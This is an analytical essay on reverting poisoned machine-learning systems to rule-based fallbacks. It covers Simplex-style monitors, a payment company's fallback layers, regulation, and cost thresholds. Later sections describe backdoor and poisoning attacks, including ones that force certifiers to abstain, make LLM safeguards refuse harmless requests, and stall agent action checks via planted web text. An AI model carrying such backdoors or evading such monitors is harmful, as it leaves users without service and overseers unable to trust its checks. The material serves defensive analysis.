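Most decisions are harder to check than a sorted list. When a computer steers an aircraft, there may be no way to tell whether a command is the right one. Sha's solution is to check whether the command would leave the aircraft in a state that the simple controller can still handle. In symbols, the command that the system carries out is

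$$u = \begin{cases} u_{\text{complex}} & \text{if } f(x, u_{\text{complex}}) \in R \\ u_{\text{simple}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where x is the current state, f gives the state that would follow from a command, and R is the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the system stable. The complex controller can make poor choices inside R, and the monitor will let them through.

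A switch that waits for visible harm may hand over to the fallback too late to prevent it. Suppose a car's fallback is a simple controller that can only brake, and the car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. Braking at 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 40 metres to stop. If the obstacle is 70 metres away and the complex controller commands the same speed for another second, the switch can allow it, because 50 metres will remain. If the obstacle is 50 metres away, the same command would leave only 30 metres, so the switch has to reject it and have the simple controller brake at once.

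Aviation engineers use the term run-time assurance for designs in which a monitor limits a complex component during operation and a simpler one can take over. Sha's main practical example of simplicity controlling complexity is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is a sophisticated program written for that aircraft. The secondary controller is based on the control laws of the Boeing 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within conditions that the secondary one can handle.

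A system can also have more than one level of fallback. SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws* describes how the flight computers on Airbus airliners from the A320 to the A380 can work under normal, alternate or direct control laws, with a mechanical backup. Engineers wrote all of these laws and none comes from training data, so a move from one to another is a fallback but not a reversion in the sense used here.

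Sha lists three conditions for the trusted part of a Simplex system. Faults in the complex component must not be able to corrupt the simple component or the switching software. The simple component must also run in time and work correctly despite every fault the designers have assumed could occur. SpamAssassin meets part of the first condition, because poisoned word counts cannot change its written rules.

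The last condition depends on which faults the designers had in mind, and engineers have often thought about accidents. The Illinois slides give the usual formula for the probability that a system runs without failure for a time t,

$$R(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

where λ is the failure rate. With one failure per 1,000 hours on average, the probability of getting through a ten-hour flight is about 99 percent. The formula assumes that failures are equally likely at any moment. A backdoor can work perfectly for thousands of hours and then fail whenever the attacker supplies the trigger, so a long record without failures says little about whether the monitor will be needed tomorrow.

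A spam filter or fraud model also lacks the kind of check behind Simplex's guarantee, so copying the three parts of Simplex does not provide that guarantee. Verifying that a payment is honest is roughly the same problem as detecting fraud, whereas verifying that a list is in order is much easier than sorting it. The monitor therefore has to rely on indirect evidence, such as a scan result, a sudden change in the model's answers or a log that shows tampering.

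### A payment company's layers of fallback

Trustly, which processes payments directly from customers' bank accounts, uses a learned model to estimate the risk that a payment is fraudulent. The model depends on data from the customers' banks, which may be missing or late. *Hierarchical Fallback Architecture for High Risk Online Machine Learning Inference* (Polleti, Del Sant and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's fallback system, which was designed for four kinds of failure: missing data, corrupted data, an unavailable model and a model that responds too slowly.

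If a group of inputs is missing or unreliable, the system sends the payment to a version of the model trained without that group. Engineers can measure each version's accuracy in advance, whereas they would have to guess how the main model would behave with faulty inputs. Polleti and colleagues put the maximum number of versions for N groups at N!, which matches their list of six versions for three groups but is wrong for larger numbers of groups. Counting every combination except all of the groups and none of them gives 2^N − 2, which is 14 for four groups, not 24. Polleti and colleagues recommend keeping only versions that are clearly better than the alternatives.

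If the main model fails to answer in time, the system can try it again. Whether it retries depends on the details of the payment, how likely another failure is, and the extra delay. In the paper's example, the whole risk assessment has 300 milliseconds and each attempt gets 100, which leaves time for at most two retries. The system can also run fallback models in parallel with the main one, so that an answer is ready if the main model fails. This wastes computing power, and Polleti and colleagues suggest reserving it for high-value payments.

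The last layer is a small risk model embedded in the main application. It uses fewer inputs and less memory, and it can run when every other model is unavailable.

Polleti and colleagues compared the models using PR-AUC, which summarises the trade-off between precision and recall in a single number, with a maximum of 1. Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, and recall is the share of fraudulent payments that the model flags. Flagging more payments raises recall but usually lowers precision. The largest gap between the main model and an ordinary fallback model was about 9.09 percent, compared with 58.06 percent for the embedded model.

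The paper doesn't specify whether these are relative differences or percentage points. If the main model scored 0.80, the embedded model would score about 0.34 if the difference is relative and 0.22 if it is in percentage points. Either would be a large drop, though PR-AUC does not translate directly into money lost to fraud.

The weak last layer does little harm in normal operation because fewer than one payment in ten million (0.00001 percent) reaches it. At 5 million payments a month, that would be fewer than one every two months. If Trustly reverted its whole service to this layer after an attack, it would decide all 5 million. The small share therefore justifies a weak fallback for outages, but not for a poisoned main model, which might be out of use for weeks. So few payments also provide almost no evidence of how well the last layer works on live traffic.

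Polleti and colleagues do not discuss poisoning, and their automatic switches would probably not respond to it. A poisoned model can answer on time, using complete and accurate data about the payment, so none of the four failures would occur. Retrying would produce the same answer. Someone would have to discover the attack by other means and force the system to use a fallback. A fallback model trained on the same payments might be poisoned too.

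### Is a model frozen in code a set of rules?

Polleti and colleagues describe Trustly's last layer as "hardcoded", which makes it sound like a set of rules. The layer doesn't change with new data, as a rule-based process requires, but people must also have written its conditions and be able to read them. The paper calls the layer a risk model and does not explain where its numbers came from.

Freezing a learned model does not make it a rule-based system. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) examines how to certify learned models for aircraft, trains and cars, and covers only models that finish training before the system enters service. It still treats these models as machine learning because data determines their behaviour, rather than instructions as in conventional software. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge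 et al., 2021) makes the same distinction.

Suppose two banks each run this line of code:

`risk = 0.8 * new_account + 0.3 * foreign_card`

An analyst at one bank chose 0.8 and 0.3 because she considers new accounts the greater danger, while a training procedure at the other fitted the same numbers to past payments. The two programs make identical decisions and will still do so next year. But an attacker who planted false examples in the payment records could have changed the second bank's numbers without anyone there editing the code. An auditor cannot see this difference in the line of code alone and needs a record of how each bank arrived at its numbers.

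A process can have readable conditions and still be a trained model. For example, a training procedure can produce a decision tree, which a programmer can print as conditions such as "if the amount exceeds €412 and the account is less than nine days old". Anyone can follow these conditions, but the €412 threshold came from the training data rather than from a person's decision. If an analyst checks each condition against other evidence and keeps only those she can justify, it seems fair to call the result a set of written rules. Copying the tree into the application without that review only changes where the model is stored.

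A rule is partly hand-written and partly learned if a person wrote its condition but a program fitted its score to examples. Poisoned examples could not have changed what the rule looks for, but they could have given it too much or too little weight.

Switching to the embedded model means falling back to a simpler learned model, unless people at Trustly chose its numbers themselves. Like any frozen model, it is safe from new poisoned examples but not from any already in its training data.

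### Legal requirements and official advice

The European expert group wrote that its draft guidelines were neither legally binding nor an official Commission document, and Informa Connect's summary also describes the final version as non-binding. In July 2020 the group turned the guidelines into a checklist that organisations can use to assess themselves.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which is binding law, covers both fallback plans and poisoning. It requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which developers may achieve through technical redundancy that may include backup or fail-safe plans. The wording on poisoning is stricter, since high-risk systems must, where appropriate, have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that manipulate their training data or the pre-trained components used in training. A developer could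 meet this requirement without falling back on written rules, for instance by keeping a trusted earlier version of the model.

Article 15 binds developers only once the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply to their kind of product, and many systems are not high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes models that assess a person's creditworthiness, except those that detect financial fraud. Article 15 would therefore normally cover a bank's loan model, but the creditworthiness entry would not bring the bank's fraud model under it. An ordinary spam filter is not on the list.

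In 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary risk management framework for AI. It recommends that organisations have mechanisms to supersede, disengage or deactivate a system whose behaviour is inconsistent with its intended use, and that they assign clear responsibility for using them. An organisation could meet this recommendation by switching to rules, handing the work to people or shutting the system down.

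Nine agencies from seven countries issued CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in December 2025 as guidance on using AI with operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment in places such as power stations and waterworks. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's web edition warns that models of an industrial process can drift over time and that AI can lead to safety processes being bypassed. An operator who prepares a rule-based fallback for such a plant should therefore check that switching to it leaves the existing safety processes in force.

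## When reverting is sound

A bank that replaces its poisoned fraud model with a rule against large payments to unfamiliar shops could defend the switch with five premises:

1. The attacker's poison has not affected the rules.
2. The rules do the job well enough.
3. The bank found out early enough for a switch to prevent harm.
4. The bank can run the rules now, on every payment.
5. The bank has decided what would end the reversion.

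If the last premise is false, the bank can't estimate how much the switch will cost, because it doesn't know how long it will have to rely on the rules. If all five premises are true, reverting would help, but whether it is better than a rollback or a shutdown depends on the expected losses from each.

### Rules derived from poisoned data

An analyst may have based a rule on data that the attacker had already corrupted. Suppose the analyst set a limit of €500 because 99 percent of last year's million payments were smaller. If the attacker had slipped 1,000 large false payments into those records, the limit would hardly have moved, since about 9,000 of the largest 10,000 payments would still be genuine. A list of blocked shops is much easier to corrupt. If the bank blocks any shop that ten customers report for fraud, ten false reports are enough to block an honest shop.

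Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006), in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, showed how an attacker can poison rules that software writes. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer, and a signature is a pattern that a firewall uses to block it, much like a body rule in SpamAssassin. People wrote most signatures by hand, too slowly to stop fast worms. Polygraph automated the work by collecting suspicious network traffic and looking for strings that copies of a worm had in common. Some worms change most of their bytes in every copy, but a few bytes usually have to stay the same for the worm to break into a computer.

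In the attack, the worm sends a harmless decoy with each copy of itself. The decoy shares some random strings with that one copy but lacks the worm's fixed bytes. Two of Polygraph's three methods group similar traffic, starting with the items whose shared strings are rarest in ordinary traffic, so they tend to pair each copy with its decoy instead of with other copies. The resulting signatures consist of random strings that the next copy won't contain.

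The third method gives each string t a score,

$$\lambda(t) = \ln \frac{P(t \mid \text{suspicious traffic})}{P(t \mid \text{ordinary traffic})}$$

and blocks traffic if the scores of its strings add up to more than a threshold. In the experiments, the worm's fixed bytes appeared in 7 of 100,459 ordinary requests. If half of the suspicious traffic consists of decoys, those bytes score about 8.9. Now suppose every decoy contains fragments of a browser's name that appears in 12 percent of ordinary requests. Each fragment scores only about 1.4, but a request with the full name contains all the fragments, and seven of them add up to about 10. Visitors with that browser now score higher than the worm. In one test, any threshold low enough to catch the worm also blocked at least 11.7 percent of ordinary requests.

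Polygraph's designers had reported that it still worked when 80 percent of the suspicious traffic was harmless. With one decoy per copy of the worm, so that decoys made up 50 percent of the suspicious traffic, Perdisci and colleagues stopped all three methods from producing a useful signature in 44 percent of runs in one group of tests and 20 percent in another. With two decoys per copy, these figures rose to 62 and 85 percent. The tests were small, with five copies of the worm in each run, and the researchers had to rebuild Polygraph from its published description, but the results are good evidence that a rule can be readable and still be poisoned.

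Poisoned data can also affect a rule through its inputs. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) examined deployed systems with millions of users and often found vulnerabilities in the ordinary program code that combined the outputs of several learned models. If a poisoned model calculates a shop's risk score, switching to an analyst's rule such as "block the payment if the shop's risk score is above 80" does not remove the model's influence.

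The bank can deal with most of this by recording where every threshold, list and score in its rules came from. After an attack, it keeps the ones an analyst can justify without the suspect data and recalculates the others from data collected before the attack. This is manageable for 50 rules, but for a blocklist with a million entries, the bank would probably have to restore an old copy that lacks recent entries.

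### Tasks without good rules

Delseny and colleagues point out that engineers generally use machine learning where no other method performs as well. For some tasks, it is hard to write any rules at all. Their example is a pedestrian detector. One dictionary defines a pedestrian as "a person going on foot", which excludes people in wheelchairs. Using "person" instead includes them, but then "person" needs a definition, and each new definition uses words that are just as hard to relate to the pixels in a camera image.

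Delseny and colleagues treat the training data in such cases as part of the system's specification, and sometimes as the only way to specify what it should do. An owner who no longer trusts the data has therefore lost part of the description needed to write the rules.

The fallback only has to do better than a model that may be poisoned, not match a clean one, and it can often do so by attempting less. *Runtime Safety Assurance* (2020) describes a six-rotor drone whose backup controller turns off the thrust and opens a parachute. Backup controllers like this are easier to design than the main one because they don't have to carry out its task. But opening a parachute is closer to a shutdown than to a reversion. An owner with only this kind of backup can stop safely but can't keep the service going.

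Some systems have no obvious way to stop safely. Evtimov and colleagues found that many uses have no simple rule for how a system should handle an invalid input.

### Late alarms

Reverting affects only the decisions that come after the switch. Suppose an attack would cause the same loss every day for ten days, and the owner discovers it at the end of the third day. Reverting can then prevent at most 70 percent of the total loss. If the attacker needed only one large transfer and it went through before the switch, reverting prevents none of the loss.

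Poisoning is likely to be discovered late. In an example from Cinà and colleagues, a firm's promotions end up in a customer's spam folder, and the customer finds out by phoning the firm to ask why the emails stopped. Automatic monitors might help. Delseny and colleagues describe some that raise an alert when incoming data differs too much from the training data, or when a network's activations form an unfamiliar pattern, but they warn that these methods are not guaranteed to be reliable. A backdoor may be especially hard for monitors to catch, because its trigger was in the training data and so may look familiar.

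This objection is decisive when one bad decision can do all the damage. It is much weaker for an attack that has to be repeated, such as one that diverts invoices every day. The warning can also come before any harm occurs. If an audit trail shows that an outsider changed the training data last week, the owner can switch to rules before the attacker uses the trigger.

### Rules that nobody has run for years

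Amazon's engineers almost never use fallbacks in distributed systems, according to the abstract of *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* (2019), an article in the company's developer library. The article gives the example of a program that tries a second way of obtaining memory when the first fails. Years may pass before any customer's computer runs out of memory at a point that triggers the backup code. If that code contains a mistake, it may make the failure worse, and the engineers who wrote it will probably have forgotten how it works.

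The same could easily happen to a bank's emergency rules. The obvious remedy is to use them all the time. SpamAssassin's written rules check every incoming message, so an owner who turns off the learned part relies on code that was already running. A bank could let its rules decide one payment in 1,000, which would give it 200 real decisions to examine daily if it handles 200,000 payments a day. It could also run the rules on all other payments without acting on the results, to test whether the software can handle the volume.

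A shortage of staff may limit the bank more than its software does. If the rules send 2 percent of the bank's payments to an analyst, and each takes two minutes, the bank needs about 17 analysts working eight-hour shifts. If they send 10 percent, it needs 83. A bank that normally refers very few payments to people would have to find and train the extra analysts during the attack.

Other programs may also depend on the model. Evtimov and colleagues saw systems in which the code that processed a model's outputs relied on those outputs having a specific distribution. If a bank's other software needs a risk score between 0 and 100, rules that return only "allow" or "block" could break it. The owner can find such problems by testing the whole system with the model turned off.

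CISA and its partner agencies advise operators of industrial plants to have failsafe mechanisms that return any process that uses AI to traditional automation or manual control. They also want staff to keep their operating skills, such as being able to check an AI system's output against temperature sensors, voltage readings or their own senses, and knowing what to do if it is wrong.

### Deciding in advance how it ends

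In traditional Simplex designs, the simple controller stays in charge once it has taken over. Delseny and colleagues list recovery from an abnormal operating mode as an open problem for systems that use machine learning. For an organisation, part of the difficulty is incentives. A manager who brings the model back takes the blame if it fails again, so the rules may stay for years. Or customers may complain so much about the rules that the organisation restores the model before repairing it.

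The owner can set the conditions for ending a reversion before knowing what the attack will look like, by deciding who has the authority to bring the model back, what evidence they need, and when they must next review the decision. Requiring proof that the model is clean wouldn't work, because some backdoors are undetectable and the proof might never come. CISA advises operators to agree with their suppliers on the conditions for disabling and enabling AI features, and to keep control over them. This matters because an operator who can't turn off a supplier's model can't revert to a rule-based system.

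### How likely poisoning has to be

An owner rarely knows for certain that a model is poisoned. Let q be the probability that it is. C is the average loss per decision under a clean model, R is the average loss under the rules, and D is the extra loss per decision if the model is poisoned. The expected loss from keeping the model is

$$(1-q)\,C + q\,(C + D) = C + qD$$

The owner should revert if this is more than R, which gives the rule

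$$qD > R - C \quad \text{or} \quad q > \frac{R-C}{D}$$

The left side of the first inequality is the expected harm from the poison, and the right side is the extra harm from using the rules instead of a clean model. Suppose a clean model gets 1 percent of decisions wrong, the rules get 4 percent wrong, and a poisoned model would get 21 percent wrong. If every mistake is equally harmful, C is 0.01, R is 0.04 and D is 0.20. The owner should revert if the probability of poisoning is above 0.03/0.20, or 15 percent.

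A backdoor does serious damage in a small number of decisions. If the trigger appears in one decision in 1,000, and each of those does as much damage as 100 ordinary mistakes, D is 0.1 and the threshold rises to 30 percent. However, the attacker may control how often the trigger appears. An attacker who hears about the investigation and uses the trigger ten times as often raises D to 1, which lowers the threshold to 3 percent. The owner should therefore estimate the damage the attacker could do before the next review, which may be far more than the damage so far.

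In the earlier model repository example, a scanner's alarm raised the probability of a backdoor from 1 percent to about 15 percent, which is roughly the threshold in the first calculation and half the threshold in the second. If two owners got the same alarm about the same model, one might be right to revert and the other to keep it running and investigate further.

The owner can measure C and R before an attack, but has to guess q and D. The formula is still useful because it shows which guesses matter. If the threshold is 3 percent and the owner thinks the probability of poisoning is between 20 and 60 percent, a more precise estimate wouldn't change the decision. The measured R may also be too optimistic, because an attacker may adapt to the rules and make them perform worse than they did in tests.

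Switching has costs of its own, such as staff time, testing and confused customers. If switching to the rules and back costs S in total, and the reversion covers N decisions, the threshold becomes

$$q > \frac{R - C + S/N}{D}$$

With the figures from the first example, and if switching does as much harm as 2,000 ordinary mistakes, the threshold is 25 percent for a reversion that lasts 100,000 decisions and 16 percent for one that lasts a million. A shorter reversion requires stronger evidence because the fixed harm of switching is spread over fewer decisions.

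The same comparison tells the owner when to go back. Once the rules are in charge, the owner will have to pay for the return sooner or later, so that cost no longer affects the choice much. In the first example, the model should come back when the probability that it is still poisoned falls below 15 percent. Suppose the owner has repaired the model but thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the repair failed. The owner then runs a test that would catch a surviving backdoor 90 percent of the time and never fails a clean model. If the model passes, the probability falls to

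$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.1}{0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4} \approx 13\%$$

This is barely enough. A wrong decision to return would mean reverting again, so the owner might reasonably wait until the probability is below 10 percent. An equally good, independent second test would reduce it to about 1.5 percent. Independence is hard to achieve, though, because a backdoor that escapes one scanner may escape a similar one for the same reason.

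### Rollback, people or shutdown

The formula compares the model only with the rules, so to compare all the options, the owner has to estimate the expected loss from each. The table uses invented figures for a model with a 50 percent chance of being poisoned, and keeps C, R and D the same as in the first example. The older version of the model has a 10 percent chance of being poisoned, and would have a loss of 0.015 if clean. The last column shows what happens if every mistake becomes 100 times as expensive while wages and the cost of lost service stay the same.

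| Option | Loss from mistakes | Wages or lost service | Total | Total if mistakes cost 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the model | 0.110 | 0 | 0.110 | 11.00 |
| Rules | 0.040 | 0 | 0.040 | 4.00 |
| Rollback | 0.035 | 0 | 0.035 | 3.50 |
| Human review | 0.005 | 0.150 | 0.155 | 0.65 |
| Shutdown | 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.30 |

Rollback narrowly beats the rules here, but only because the owner is fairly sure that the older version is clean. If the chance that it is poisoned were above 12.5 percent, the rules would be better. When mistakes are 100 times as expensive, shutdown is the best option and human review comes second. Reversion therefore suits a middle range of stakes, where mistakes matter but the service can tolerate some of them. The last column also leaves out the danger of interrupting the service, which in a hospital or a power station can be as great as the danger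 of the mistakes.

Rollback can be harder than the table suggests. Evtimov and colleagues found that systems that store a model's outputs may need to keep old versions of the model running alongside the new one until enough new outputs exist. This delays the release of a repaired model, but it may also leave an old version ready to take over.

Another option is to switch to a second model trained on different data. Delseny and colleagues list separate training sets as a protection against corrupted training data, but they consider it hard to show that two models won't fail in the same way. For example, two models trained on the public web could both have learned from the same poisoned page.

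### Six constructed cases

The cases below are hypothetical, as are their numbers, except where they repeat results from the studies already described.

The dictionary attack on SpamBayes, an email filter, made it misclassify 36 percent of legitimate mail. If half of all incoming mail is legitimate, the attack adds a loss of 0.18 per message. If reverting adds a loss of 0.03 per message, it is justified once the probability that the filter is poisoned exceeds about 17 percent. An owner who finds a third of the office's mail in the spam folder has strong evidence that the probability is higher than that. SpamAssassin's written rules are ready to take over, so the case for reverting is strong.

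In a focused attack on one competitor's bid, D is only 0.05 if the bid is one message in 10,000 and losing it does as much harm as 500 ordinary mistakes. The threshold is then 60 percent. Once the owner suspects which sender is the target, writing a single rule that delivers all mail from that sender, and leaving the rest of the filter alone, makes more sense than reverting.

**Card fraud.** Suppose a backdoor makes a bank's model approve fraudulent payments, with the same D of 0.1 and threshold of 30 percent as before. Payments above €500 make up 5 percent of the total but would account for 80 percent of the attacker's damage. For those payments alone, D is 1.6, and the bank should revert them to rules if the probability of poisoning is above 2 percent. For smaller payments, D is about 0.02, which is less than the cost of using rules. The bank should keep using the model for these even if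 it is certain that the model is poisoned, unless the attacker starts using smaller payments. The bank should also check the rules' limits and blocklists before relying on them, because they probably came from the same payment records as the training data.

Suppose a hospital uses a model to warn nurses when a patient on a ward is getting worse. The hospital also has a paper chart that gives points, chosen by clinicians, for an abnormal pulse, breathing rate or blood pressure. If an attacker trained the model to give no alert for some patients, the attack would be hard to notice because the model gives no alert for healthy patients either. Waiting for evidence of an attack before reverting to the chart would therefore be dangerous.

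The model only advises, though, so the hospital can use both it and the chart, and have a nurse visit any patient whom either one flags. A poisoned model can't suppress the chart's warnings. If the model normally produces 8 alerts a day and the chart 16, the nurses have to answer up to 24. In an example about maintaining a generator, CISA recommends keeping false alarms rare to avoid tiring the operators, and the same concern applies to nurses. If the attacker's aim is to flood the ward with false alarms, using both adds those alarms to the chart's alerts, so the hospital should turn off the model and rely on the chart.

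**Adaptive traffic signals.** A learned model adjusts the length of green lights to the traffic. The fallback is a timetable written by an engineer. Separate hardware prevents conflicting lights from being green together under either system, so poisoning can cause delays but can't give crossing streams of cars a green light at the same time. If the average wait is 30 seconds under a clean model, 40 under the timetable and 100 under a poisoned model, the city should revert when the probability of poisoning is above 14 percent (10/70). The city can practise reverting by running the timetable every Sunday. The main weakness is that the timetable may be based on data from the same road sensors as the model, so the engineer should use counts from before the attack.

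Suppose a car maker discovers that someone poisoned the images used to train its road-sign recognition system. An engineer could write a rule that looks for red octagons, but it would miss faded or half-hidden stop signs and accept a picture of one in an advertisement. Delseny and colleagues describe the same problem for pedestrians, although a standard sign is much easier to define than a person.

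The car maker can replace part of the model's function with a map of speed limits and stop signs. The map works without reading images but misses temporary signs at roadworks, so the car could also drive more slowly and ask the driver to watch for signs. That might be an acceptable fallback for a car that only displays the limit to its driver. A driverless car would need to stop somewhere safe, and the maker would have to keep the fleet off the road until it could replace the model. For both kinds of car, the switch has to happen before the journey, because a misread stop sign leaves a few seconds at most to react.

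Suppose a company uses a language model as a support agent that answers 10,000 customer requests a day and issues refunds. Written menus and fixed answers can handle 40 percent of the requests, such as questions about delivery times. Staff would have to handle the other 6,000, which would take 75 people at six minutes per request. If the company has ten, most customers will get no answer, and calling this a reversion would hide that the company has shut down most of the service.

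The refunds are easier to separate from the conversation. A fixed program can approve refunds of up to €50 within 30 days of purchase, send the money only to the original card, and pass everything else to a person. The program should read the order from the company's database, because the model's summary could contain false details. A poisoned model could still give customers bad advice, so the company has to decide whether it can tolerate that while it looks for a clean replacement. If the model gives advice about medicines, the company probably can't tolerate it and should close the chat, even though it has no substitute.

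## How an attacker can exploit the fallback

An attacker may poison a model to make its owner stop using it. In the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, for example, ordinary spam reaches the inbox once the victim turns the filter off. Reverting to written rules keeps some protection, but the attacker then only has to get past the rules, which may be easier than getting past the model.

Such an attacker doesn't have to damage the model. Suppose a bank will revert to its rules if it thinks there is more than a 15 percent chance that its fraud model is poisoned. Criminals who already know how to avoid those rules could plant clumsy false payments in the bank's records and wait for an investigator to find them. Before treating these payments as a reason to revert, the bank should retrain a copy of the model without them and check whether the copy makes different decisions. If it doesn't, the discovery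 shows only that somebody could tamper with the records, though that person may also have planted better-hidden poison.

An automatic switch is easier to exploit, because nobody examines the evidence before the fallback takes over.

### Forcing a model to abstain

Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, studied a system that switches to a fallback automatically. For each answer from an image classifier, a program called a certifier tries to prove that no small change to the image would alter the answer. (The certificates for voting models cover changes to the training data instead.) If the certifier can't find a proof, the model abstains and the fallback decides. The researchers planted backdoors whose trigger makes the proof fail, so an attacker can activate the fallback at will.

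In one experiment with handwritten digits, the certifier could prove 88.3 percent of an unpoisoned model's answers on images with the trigger. Poisoning 1 percent of the training data reduced this to 3.5 percent in one model and 15.6 percent in a second model with the same settings. On images without the trigger, the certifier could prove 86.6 percent of the second model's answers and 87.5 percent of an unpoisoned model's, so ordinary testing would hardly have shown a difference.

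The paper's abstract gives a drop of up to 95 percentage points for 1 percent poisoned data, but the detailed results show that the attacker in that case controlled the whole training procedure. Poisoned data alone caused drops of up to about 85 points. On traffic signs, the poisoned data reduced the share of provable answers from 83 to 41 percent, even though the model was trained in a way designed to make proofs easier.

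On digits, the same kind of training sometimes prevented the abstentions but not the wrong answers. Even when the certifier had to rule out the largest changes tested, it found proofs for 93.6 percent of the images with the trigger. But models trained this way were right on only 8.8 percent of such images on average, about as often as random guessing. A proof shows only that an answer is stable, so the system would have accepted many wrong answers instead of using the fallback.

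Existing defences did little. Neural Cleanse found nothing because this backdoor does not favour any class, and a second detector also failed. Pruning three-quarters of the units in one layer raised the share of provable answers on triggered digits from 15.6 to 38 percent, compared with 91 percent on clean digits.

Most of these networks were small, because certifiers work poorly on large ones. In a test with a larger network, the certifier could prove only 20 percent of answers on clean traffic signs at one setting, and the attack reduced this to 10 percent. Such a system would send most images to the fallback even without an attack.

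### The cost of abstaining

Laidlaw (2019) points out in *Playing it Safe* that abstaining does less harm than a wrong answer in many safety-critical applications. That is a good reason to let a model abstain on a single doubtful case, but each abstention can do more harm when there are many.

Lorenz and colleagues describe two ways the whole system can suffer. If the fallback is less accurate than the model, the system's average usefulness is

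$$u_{\text{total}} = (1-a)\,u_{\text{model}} + a\,u_{\text{fallback}}$$

where a is the share of cases in which the model abstains. Suppose the model is right 98 percent of the time and a set of written rules 80 percent. Raising a from 3 to 90 percent lowers the total from about 0.975 to 0.818. This is the same kind of average as in the earlier formula for reverting single decisions, except that an attacker now influences the share.

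To raise the abstention rate a that far, the attacker has to get the trigger into most of the inputs. If the model abstains on 3 percent of ordinary inputs and 96.5 percent of inputs with the trigger, an attacker who adds the trigger to a tenth of the inputs raises a to about 12 percent. The total then falls only to 0.958.

The second formula covers fallbacks that are accurate but expensive:

$$c_{\text{total}} = c_{\text{model}} + a\,c_{\text{fallback}}$$

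The model always runs first, so the fallback's work comes on top of the model's computation. Lorenz and colleagues give the example of an app store that scans every submission for malware and sends the uncertain ones to human reviewers. An attacker could put the trigger into a software library that many developers use, and honest developers would then spread it in their apps. If the store receives 10,000 submissions a day, raising a, the share sent to reviewers, from 2 to 80 percent increases the daily reviews from 200 to 8,000. At ten minutes per review, the store would need 167 reviewers instead of five, each working an eight-hour shift.

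The delay can also last much longer than the attack. If the store's staff can review 500 submissions a day, one day of the attack leaves 7,500 waiting. After that, 200 new submissions need review each day, so the staff can clear only 300 of the old ones a day, and the backlog lasts 25 days.

Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes an accidental overload of this kind. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, its driverless cars treated dark traffic signals as four-way stops, but sometimes asked for confirmation that a choice was safe. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but their requests came so close together that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in already congested streets. According to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, an account of a city hearing, at least three cars obstructed emergency services,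 and an ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

The outage made many of the cars request help at once, even though nobody had attacked them. An attacker with a widespread trigger would try to cause the same thing. Smart Cities Dive reported in January 2026 that Waymo was updating its cars with more information about regional power cuts. If this lets the cars make more decisions without requesting help, it lowers *a* in the formula.

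### False alarms in language-model safeguards

Many chatbots have a safeguard that refuses dangerous-looking requests. Refusing is a simple fallback, and an attacker can try to trigger it on harmless requests.

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested attackers who could add a short text to another person's requests, for example by tampering with that person's software. Attackers with full knowledge of Llama Guard 3, a model that screens requests to chatbots, could make it block more than 97 percent of legitimate requests. Attackers who could only submit requests and read the answers made it block between 51 and 87 percent, but made GPT-4o block less than 16 percent.

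The researchers also tried two existing defences. Both weakened the attack, but with either one the safeguard caught fewer than 30 percent of unsafe requests and blocked more than 10 percent of safe ones even when nobody was attacking it.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that harmless cues can become associated with refusal during safety training, which offers a partial explanation for such false alarms. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) notes that most models refuse harmless requests more often as training makes them safer against harmful ones. An owner who tightens a safeguard after an attack may therefore make false alarms easier to provoke.

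An attacker can produce the same effect by poisoning the training data, without changing every request. Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025), in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, trained models to refuse harmless questions about a chosen topic or group. With 2 percent poisoned fine-tuning data, one model refused 68 percent of those questions. Even with 12 percent poisoned data, the models they tested refused only about 2 percent of questions on other topics, and the detection methods they tried missed the attack.

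An alarm that monitors the overall refusal rate could miss it too. If the chosen group sends 2 percent of all questions, refusing 68 percent of those raises the overall rate by less than 1.4 percentage points. The owner would have to compare refusal rates between groups to notice that one was getting the fallback most of the time.

An attacker can also stall a safeguard instead of provoking a refusal. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied language models that check each action of an AI agent before it goes ahead. Text on a web page or in a file could make these checks take up to 148 times as long. Limiting the length of a check did not solve the problem, because at the limit the owner must either allow the action, which lets an attacker bypass the check, or block it, which denies service to legitimate users.

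GPT-4o resisted false alarms better than smaller models, but a stronger model is not a general solution because Zhou and colleagues found that more capable safeguards could take even longer to finish.

### Learning the rules

An attacker can learn written rules by testing them, and what they learn stays useful until somebody edits the rules. For example, a bank might block payments above €500 to shops where the customer has never paid before. If criminals know the limit is a whole number of euros below 1,024, they can find it with about ten test payments, halving the range each time. They can then take €5,000 in ten payments of €500. They could also pay a shop €1 first, after which the rule no longer applies to payments there.

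SpamAssassin is even easier for spammers to evade because its standard rules are public. They can install the filter and rewrite a message until it passes. Zhou and colleagues describe hand-written rules for AI agents as fast and predictable but easy to get around with ordinary language, though they cite other work for this and did not test it themselves.

A learned model that no longer trains on new data has the same weakness, and attackers also evade models that keep training. But an attacker usually needs fewer tests to work out a short list of rules than to work out a model with hundreds of inputs.

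The value of a reversion can therefore fall while the rules stay the same. Suppose the rules stop 80 percent of fraud at first, and each week a tenth of the criminals whom they still stop learn to avoid them. If all the criminals attempt equal amounts of fraud, the share that the rules stop after t weeks is

$$0.8 \times 0.9^{t}$$

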